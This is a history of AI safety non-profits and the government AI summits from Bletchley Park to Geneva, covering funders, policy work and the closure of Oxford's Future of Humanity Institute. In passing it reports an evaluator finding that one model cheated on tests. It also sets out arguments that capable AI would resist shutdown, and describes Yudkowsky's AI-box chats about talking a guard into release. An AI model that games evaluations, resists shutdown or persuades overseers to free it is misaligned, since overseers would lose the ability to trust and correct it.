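# AI safety organisations and the government AI summits: a history

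## The organisations, the summits and the ways to take part

AI safety organisations are non-profits that work mainly to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), through research, policy advice or campaigning. The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in 2000, but most are less than ten years old. Many people in them worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

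Since 2023 governments have held international meetings on AI at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The next is in Geneva in June 2027. The meetings gave AI safety organisations fixed dates on which political leaders would talk about AI in public, and so a reason to lobby those leaders beforehand. When the organisations attend, they do so as guests.

The first summit dealt mainly with frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could do similar harm. The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and a model that worried delegates in 2023 would have modest abilities by the standards of late 2026.

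### The kinds of organisation

Research institutes work on the technical problems of making AI systems do what people intend and detecting when they don't. One is the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its *Field Building Projects* describes the workshops, competitions and fellowships it runs for other researchers alongside its own studies.

Think tanks advise officials on policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which dates from 2018, had about 40 staff in 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University does similar work but is a borderline case, since its analysts cover the security aspects of many technologies. CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, for instance, is a study of how many Americans build AI for a living, which officials might want to know even if they aren't worried about a catastrophe.

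Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The non-profit METR found in mid-2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had assessed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*.

Campaign groups such as ControlAI, which started in 2023, pay staff to press politicians and the public for particular laws. Volunteer movements want similar things but depend on their members' unpaid time. PauseAI US is a grassroots non-profit that seeks an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed, as the podcaster Shapira, a member, explained when introducing its director, Holly Elmore, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

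The labels are loose. The Center for AI Safety, for example, does advocacy as well as research. The definition excludes AI companies' own safety teams and the AI safety institutes that several governments run to test advanced models and study their risks.

AI ethics and digital-rights groups are separate from AI safety organisations and focus mainly on harms that AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and unfair treatment at work. For most of the 2010s the two groups had little to do with each other. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, recalled that only a small group used the term "AI safety", which referred to largely theoretical catastrophes, while researchers on algorithmic bias saw their work as a different field.

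People dispute whether that border makes sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, a definition that includes work on bias and privacy. They think many safety researchers would probably agree if asked, yet people in the field often treat those topics as marginal in practice. The field's boundaries also affect whom politicians regard as experts and invite to discussions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the opposite view. He told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different problems and need different names.

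Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a good case about how a research field should set its priorities, but the narrower usage works better for tracking who asked governments for what. The two sets of groups often wanted different things, and their quarrel became public around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. They have since found some common ground. In 2026 ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with a long-standing focus on existential risk, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious bodies. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* described researchers from the rival camps joining forces that August out of shared frustration at the speed of AI development. Some critics still called talk of existential risk a distraction.

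### How many people work in the field

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from roughly 400 in 2022. The 2025 figure comes from two lists, one of technical groups (70 entries, 645 staff) and one of groups doing policy, advocacy and similar work (45 entries, 489 staff). The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had, counting part-timers as fractions. For broad organisations, the compiler also guessed what share of the staff worked on safety.

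So the number is rough. Of the 1,134 staff, 230 work at five bodies that are not AI safety non-profits in the sense used here: the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A few bodies appear on both lists, and one appears twice on the same list. Other errors make the count too low. The lists leave out many Chinese groups and most university researchers who work on safety without using the label, and a member of one Berkeley centre put its technical staff at about 18 where the list had 10. Allowing for all this, the non-profit part of the field probably had fewer than a thousand people in 2025.

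It has very likely grown since. Training fellowships were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, though many of them will not find a job in the field. Growth has also been uneven. In July 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, counted only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations in Washington.

Counts of company staff are no more reliable. Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, found 373 people doing safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Three of the companies said the count was too low, but none of them supplied a better number. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 lists counted 40. Hiring may explain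 some of that gap, but much of it must come from different definitions of safety work.

### How a summit works

No treaty set up the summit series, and it has no permanent secretariat. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) describes the series as a chain of improvised events. The host country decides whom to invite, sets the main agenda and does most of the organising, with help from a small working group.

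Even the choice of the next host is informal. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Switzerland had expressed interest in hosting and arranged the money before its president announced at the New Delhi summit that Geneva would host the next one. By August 2026 the Swiss government had a motto ("Bridging Innovation and Trust"), a budget of about 6 million Swiss francs and a delegate in charge, the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* adds that the government will accept sponsorship but has ruled out undue influence by sponsors. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

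The host's power over the agenda is visible in the names alone.

| Date | Host | Official name | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration; Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by companies |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
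| 16–21 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | None yet |

Each summit so far has produced a declaration or statement, none of them legally binding. The New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is typical. Its signatories repeatedly "take note of" voluntary frameworks and platforms, and they promise almost nothing that an outsider could later check. That may help explain why it has 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

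Velasco and colleagues nonetheless count the first two summits as successes, because a regular date puts pressure on everyone to have something to show. At Seoul, for example, governments got companies to promise to present their risk management frameworks in time for Paris. This judgement comes from people sympathetic to the summits. The co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind and of several AI safety organisations, and organisers of earlier summits took part in their workshop. Velasco and colleagues also saw the weakness of relying so heavily on each host, and proposed a small standing team and an agenda shared between successive hosts.

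### Where outside groups can act

Most of the useful work happens before the leaders arrive, including the hosts' consultations. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley Park meeting, was published five weeks earlier and covered public engagement, including an online question session with the responsible minister. Another minister later told the UK Parliament that officials had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders, but that number does not show whose advice the officials took.

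Influencing the wording of a summit declaration is harder, because governments negotiate the text among themselves. Before New Delhi, officials in Brussels sent member states a revised draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), under a marking that restricted further distribution. Campaigners could comment on such a draft only if an official chose to share it. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had approved the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, so organisations that waited until the summit to seek changes were too late, at least with the European Union. The process was less orderly in New Delhi, where Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration emerged late on Saturday, though most people had expected it on the Friday.

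A group can also try to shape the process itself. For example, Velasco and colleagues published the memo, addressed to decision-makers, just before the Paris summit. It had co-authors from the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The best way to take part during a summit is to attend, as civil society groups did at Bletchley Park and Paris, but attendees are not admitted to every meeting. On the second day at Bletchley Park, a smaller meeting discussed the safety testing of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company units as participants, but no non-profits.

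Groups without a seat can hold a side event, a meeting around the summit with no formal role in the negotiations. Opportunities for these have grown with the summits. In Paris, the two days of high-level talks ended a week-long programme that, according to the IEEE Computer Society, began with two days on science and a weekend on culture. The Geneva summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, a large annual United Nations event, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Side events put an organisation near ministers and journalists, but any further effect depends on who attends. Groups can also protest outside without an invitation, though protests reach officials mainly through the press.

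After a summit, watchdogs check whether the promises are kept. No court or inspectorate enforces them, so the main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment, which depends on someone publicising the failure. Company promises are easier to check than declarations because a firm has either published a safety framework (its rules for which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) or it hasn't. Watchdogs also check whether companies follow the law. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, The Midas Project argued in July 2026 that SpaceXAI may have broken a Californian statute by releasing its model Grok 4.5 without a transparency report.

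### Inside and outside strategies

People in the field sort this activity into inside and outside strategies. An inside strategy seeks influence through advice, staff placements and private access to officials. Commenting on a draft declaration is one example. An outside strategy seeks influence through public pressure, including protests, petitions, media work and elections. Picketing a summit venue falls into this group. Checking whether promises were kept can belong to either strategy, depending on whether the results go to a ministry or a newspaper.

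For most of its history, the AI safety field preferred to influence policy from the inside. Transformer's November 2025 article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* links that approach to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British institute that tests new models, and some of the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. Other groups also wanted these measures, so it is hard to say how much credit the insiders deserve. President Trump later rescinded the order, and by the time of the article the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its Act.

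Critics also complain that the inside strategy compromises the people who practise it. Companies can point to their safety researchers as proof of good intentions while they build ever more powerful models, a practice known as "safetywashing". Elmore, of PauseAI US, told Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

The main argument against building a public movement is that organisers would lose control of the message. Leicht, whom Transformer also quotes, expects that a mass movement would end up promoting unworkable proposals and that its wilder protesters would discredit the sober organisations. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote a report on the question for the research group Social Change Lab, thinks experts underrate the public's ability to follow a complicated subject. She points to the climate movement, where groups with very different tactics have helped each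 other because they share a goal. But screenwriters on strike over AI, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers who fear extinction have no such shared goal, and Rogers is unsure whether they could find one.

Money has recently made the outside route more practical, especially in American elections. In 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that funds on the safety side had also become a major force by October 2026. Little of this money seems to reach volunteers. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes grassroots groups as badly short of funds compared with the rest of the field. Gates once founded such a group, and so is hardly neutral but knows its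 finances firsthand.

An organisation can both advise governments and campaign in public. The Future of Life Institute contributed to the memo on how governments should run the summits, and a year later it signed a public declaration with trade unions and churches. Doing both makes it harder to keep the trust of officials, who may stop sharing drafts with people who campaign against them, and of volunteers, who may wonder what their leaders agreed to in private.

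## 2000–2013: the first institutes and their backers

On 27 July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It is the oldest AI safety organisation, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Singularity" was the futurists' word for a point at which machines improve too fast for people to follow. The institute began by trying to build the technology it now campaigns to halt. It told the American tax authorities that its purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2001 it began work on a programming language for the job, which it abandoned two years later.

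Yudkowsky soon concluded that a machine far cleverer than people would not necessarily share their morality. Accounts differ on when this changed the institute's course. A common date is 2005, the year it moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI itself puts the change between 2000 and 2003, while Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, found no clear date. For more than a decade, the institute probably worried about the dangers while still thinking it might build such a machine itself. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed wiki chronology, lists guidelines on friendly AI from 2001, but also support for OpenCog, a project to build general-purpose AI, in 2008. Even the institute's 2013 mission statement kept open the option to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence" if necessary.

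### The argument they shared

Yudkowsky's institute and its later allies were united by the belief that nobody would be able to correct a machine that was much more capable than people and pursued different goals. They concluded that its makers had to get the goals right before switching it on.

Some of the ideas behind the first institutes go back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one such task, the machine could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

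Later writers gave reasons to doubt that such a machine would be docile. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, argued that skill at predicting and planning can go with any goal, so a brilliant machine would not necessarily work out for itself what is worth wanting. He called this the orthogonality thesis. His best-known example is a machine with the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued more generally that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. Machines with different goals would therefore all have a reason to resist being switched off.

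Burden explains that the obvious repairs don't work well either. Suppose the designers ask for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting and turns the planet into counting equipment. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues later studied the off switch. A machine that values shutdown too little will resist it, and one that values it too much will misbehave until someone presses the button. If the machine values shutdown and continued operation equally, it loses nothing by being shut down and so has a reason to take huge risks.

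Yudkowsky also tried to show that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. From 2002 he held online chats in which he played an AI in a sealed box and another person played the guard. He says he persuaded three of the five guards to let him out, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* The chats are weak evidence about real machines, because there were only five and a human played the AI.

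All of this was speculation, as the astronomer Martin Rees, a future ally, said at the time. His book *Our Final Century* (2003) placed people who predicted a singularity at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or past it, and compared their belief to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven. Burden thinks Rees's scepticism was reasonable, given how little theory or data there was. Burden also questions the assumption that an advanced AI would single-mindedly maximise something, since people are intelligent and mostly don't. That objection weakens the paperclip story more than the general worry, because a system could resist correction without maximising anything.

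Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue* that dwelling on the worst conceivable outcome draws attention away from how AI is embedded in society and makes it harder to regulate the harms AI already does. That objection is serious now, but it was weaker in 2005, when governments had barely begun to regulate AI and there was much less attention to divert.

### Transhumanists and two rich donors

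Several of the people who took the argument seriously already knew one another. In the 1990s Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, for example by greatly lengthening their lives. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the Singularity Institute sponsored its conferences in 2004 and 2005.

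This background helps explain why they came to the subject so early. They hoped for superintelligence and thought it achievable, so they had a reason to ask what could go wrong with it. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom, in his first writing on existential risk, treated machine intelligence and nanotechnology as possible threats to humanity's rise to a transhuman future.

Their first very rich backer was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In the winter of 2005–06 he matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000, then joined its board of advisers. In May 2006 the institute helped launch the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for scientists, investors and enthusiasts, unrelated to the later government summits. The San Francisco Chronicle described the first one, at Stanford University, as a coming-out party for transhumanism. Seven took place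 before the institute sold the event to Singularity University, a training company, in December 2012.

The institute remained small and fragile. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's first matching donation. In 2011 the institute was working out of four flats in downtown Berkeley.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped found Skype, became interested in AI safety after coming across one of Yudkowsky's essays online in 2007. He wrote a program to collect the rest, more than a thousand articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading them. He then met Yudkowsky for four hours at a Panera Bread in California, and afterwards gave the institute $5,000. Popular Science reported that by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000 and was dividing his donations among 11 organisations with different approaches, in the hope that one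 of them would work.

Tallinn paid for research into the dangers of AI while also putting money into companies that might bring those dangers about. Fortune (2020) describes him as an early backer of OpenAI, and Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* lists early investments in DeepMind and Anthropic.

Thiel probably mattered more to MIRI than Tallinn did in the early years. In April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed almost equal lifetime totals of $1,627,000 for Thiel's foundation and $1,631,447 for Tallinn, including matching funds. But Thiel's foundation had already reached $1.6 million by 2018, while most of Tallinn's total seems to have come later.

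### LessWrong

Yudkowsky's essays brought the institute staff as well as donors. From 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. In late 2008 they argued there at length over how suddenly machine intelligence might take off. In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community blog on rationality, decision theory and AI. Many people who joined the institute's visiting fellows programme had first come across the institute on LessWrong.

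Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* chapter by chapter in 2010. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, surveys later identified the story as a first point of contact for at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by academics outside the field, lists web forums and career advice among the ways the community developed and spread its ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world outside the universities, researchers escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. That seems right for these years, when the people who wrote the arguments, judged them and funded more of them often read the same website.

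In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long and severe critique of the institute on LessWrong. He doubted that it could produce useful or measurable results and objected to its reliance on theory without evidence. Karnofsky knew the organisation fairly well by then, having questioned its staff in 2011 and corresponded about it with Tallinn. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had joined their first call.

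The institute was already narrowing its work under Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November. By early 2013 it had sold its summits, changed its name and turned to mathematical research. Open Philanthropy, a funder that Karnofsky helped to start, later found that the institute had made limited progress on this research.

### Oxford and Cambridge

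Bostrom, meanwhile, found money to pursue the same questions inside a university. James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology and lived on his own island in Bermuda, was planning to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom heard about this from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, he also sat beside Martin at a dinner and won him over. Ough heard only second-hand versions of this story, because Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner was which and Martin died in 2013.

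In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially for three years.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest record of what followed. Sandberg worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed, and he warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete. By his figures, Martin's school at Oxford provided 60% of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016, while the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors provided 20% each. The first grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million over about six years, and in its early days FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom.

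The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had to take on some work for the money. The European Union funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and staff did the required studies while keeping time for the questions they cared about more. Amlin, an insurer, later paid for research on the risk models that insurers share.

FHI's focus shifted gradually towards AI. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke and AI was one of several topics. The next year Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2011 FHI held its first conference specifically on AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for a new company called DeepMind. By the end of 2012 FHI had hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on technical safety.

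Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn contributed nearly $200,000. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's first executive director.

CSER also studied climate change, nuclear war and biological weapons. Tallinn told Popular Science that these were "really just gateway drugs", familiar dangers that would draw people in and lead them to worry about AI. The researchers working on these subjects probably did not all see them that way.

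### Why governments hardly came into it

If the danger lay in a faulty design, preventing it was a job for programmers and mathematicians, with philosophers to say what goals a machine should have and donors to fund the work. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", reflects this view. The machine would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agreed. The proposal had no obvious role for a parliament, and a minister in 2005 had little to act on because nobody had a system remotely like the ones under discussion.

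FHI had more reason than the Singularity Institute to think about policy, because Martin's school pressed its researchers to answer "so what?" and was willing to pay for policy outreach. Even so, much of FHI's early contact with practical decision-makers was with insurers. One of its research associates started the Lighthill Risk Network to give them scientific advice, years before the Amlin project.

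Researchers began advising governments on existential risk a little later. In 2014 Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead of FHI contributed to the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser, and in October 2015 Bostrom spoke at the United Nations.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

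Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An FHI administrator invented a joke unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The hiring freezes and the faculty's limited capacity left much of a £13.3 million grant from 2018 unspent.

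He also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and badly handled its growth from an informal group into a larger organisation.

Sandberg's list of what worked at FHI includes taking up subjects before they were fashionable and staying with them for years. He concludes that long-term funding with few conditions is worth more than large sums. FHI's history supports this conclusion, since the institute produced widely cited work with a handful of people and could not spend its biggest grant.

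The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed many former staff, spread the blame more evenly in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In his account, FHI comes across as difficult for the university to deal with. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail when they should have used Outlook. Once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter complaining that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff said this was badly received.

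Ough is more independent than Sandberg, though the magazine that published the article discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy too. His most telling evidence is that the Global Priorities Institute, which also studied very broad questions but in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. So hostility to big questions about the future can't be the whole explanation.

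FHI's reputation had suffered as well. In January 2023 Bostrom learnt that Émile Torres, a former supporter turned critic, was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians in 1996. The email said that black people were less intelligent than white people and spelled out a racial slur. Bostrom published it himself with an apology. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Torres was not persuaded. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reports that Torres called FHI's outlook a "noxious ideology".

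Bostrom told Ough that the university said it was closing FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted this. In a statement to Cherwell, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers but gave no reason, and the head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough. Most of what is known about the quarrel therefore comes from people who worked at FHI.

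In 2021, three years before FHI closed, its largest team, the AI governance researchers, left the university and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, they left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

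## 2014–2022: from research institutes to policy organisations

In 2014 the worries of a few small institutes reached a much wider audience. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden thinks this publicity may have helped attract the researchers and money that came in the following years. The book was also well timed, because since 2012 faster computers had let researchers train much larger neural networks, an old technique loosely inspired by the brain, and the results kept surprising professional AI developers.

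Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 with the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Tallinn and two younger researchers, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI was good at bringing well-known people together and then getting them to sign documents, but it did little research of its own.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

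FLI held its first big conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and kept journalists out. Musk, Hassabis and academics from mainstream AI research attended. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the conference a landmark and credits it with an open letter signed by more than 8,000 people and an accompanying research agenda.

The letter was mild. Its signatories agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and the agenda listed the control of very advanced machines alongside ordinary engineering problems, such as proving that a program meets its specification. A professor could sign without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. Musk then gave FLI $10 million, and that July FLI awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. The grants probably did more for the field than the signatures, because universities could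 now pay people to study the subject.

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. The participants drew up principles for AI and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. Some deal with everyday matters such as privacy. Under others, developers should cooperate instead of cutting corners on safety, and should build superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task) only for the benefit of all humanity. Several thousand AI researchers signed the list. By Belfield's count, more than a dozen other groups later published their own principles. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar list. Neither the resolution nor any of these sets of principles was binding.

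It is also hard to tell how many of the later lists were influenced by Asilomar. Google published its list in June 2018, after more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter against its work on a Pentagon project called Maven, and their anger explains the list better than the conference does.

Belfield gives two reasons why AI researchers could get results. First, they were experts who broadly agreed with one another and reached officials early, before the terms of the debate were fixed. Second, they were hard to replace, which gave them power over their employers. In April 2018, for instance, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon made clear that it would not develop autonomous weapons. FLI published the boycott letter. It had also published a letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, which 4,500 AI and robotics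 researchers eventually signed, but the international ban they wanted did not follow.

Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses "AI community" very broadly. He includes Google's protesters and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, so much of the success he describes belongs to people with no particular interest in human extinction. But he also warned that the researchers' influence would shrink as AI became less of a novelty and more of a party-political subject, and that warning has held up well.

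### Halfway into the universities

The field gained academic standing more slowly than it gathered signatures. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. This made it harder for sceptics to dismiss the subject as a hobby of people who didn't know how AI worked.

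Researchers also found parts of the problem that they could test. Burden describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid games, each built around a particular kind of failure. In some, a program can collect points without doing the intended task, while in others it can do the task but cause damage along the way. The leading learning algorithms of the time did badly on these games. Even people who thought superintelligence was nonsense could find that interesting and try to write a better algorithm.

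In 2017, only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that by 2021 safety workshops were regularly held at the main AI conferences, but the field still had no independent conference. Many academics stayed away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to the feeling that somebody is trying to recruit you to a religion.

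### Advisers to governments

Meanwhile, governments had started to ask for advice. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts on AI, including Tallinn. Belfield notes that the commissioner Margrethe Vestager strongly indicated that European regulation would build on the group's work. Several new organisations set out to provide such advice, mostly through an inside strategy of working directly with policymakers.

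The political scientist Allan Dafoe built up the Centre for the Governance of AI within FHI, with Open Philanthropy as a major funder. It has influenced government most clearly through its people. Jade Leung, one of its founders, later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI safety institute, where she helped decide how the government tests new models.

Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research arm, founded CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy over five years. In 2021 its analyst Saif Khan recommended that the United States and its allies restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment. Khan and Matheny both went to work at the White House, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the tools for making them. The US government had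 been pressing the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines since the first Trump administration, so the policy did not originate with CSET, but CSET supplied much of the public analysis and some of the officials.

In London, Angus Mercer co-founded the body that became the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in 2019. Tallinn is one of its donors. In June 2021 the centre published *Future Proof*, a report written with Toby Ord of FHI. It urged ministers to prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI. Three months later, the British government said in its National AI Strategy that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. That wording is very close to what the centre had been asking for, but researchers at Oxford and Cambridge had been telling officials similar things, so the centre can claim only part of the credit.

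The Future Society is less closely tied to existential risk than the other organisations in this group. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2014, and public agencies have paid for much of its work. With funding from Germany's development agency, it helped Rwanda write a national AI policy, which the Rwandan cabinet approved in 2023. None of the other organisations can show such a direct effect, but the policy is mainly about economic development.

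Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer set up the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva in 2021 to work with the United Nations. Its early funding came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good. In 2023 the UN's office for disaster risk reduction published a study by the institute's staff on existential risk and rapid technological change. Studies like this do not bind governments, but diplomats can cite them.

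Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had moved in these circles, thought the approach was unhealthy. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she named CSET and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among the institutions through which effective altruists spread their ideas. She granted that the method worked but objected that the barriers between universities, think tanks and the press exist to restrain favours and bias, so a movement that uses funding to cross them will eventually lose rigour and fairness. In 2021, she and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had concluded that much of the methodology used to study existential risk made no sense.

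The record of these five bodies partly supports her. Where they had an effect, it was usually through a person who changed jobs or a phrase in an official document, and an outsider can't easily check either. But most think tanks work this way, including industry-funded ones.

### The money

Open Philanthropy paid for more of this than anyone else. Its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Karnofsky, who had severely criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, said publicly in 2016 that he had changed his mind and now thought AI risk deserved large sums. The following year Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then still a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined its board.

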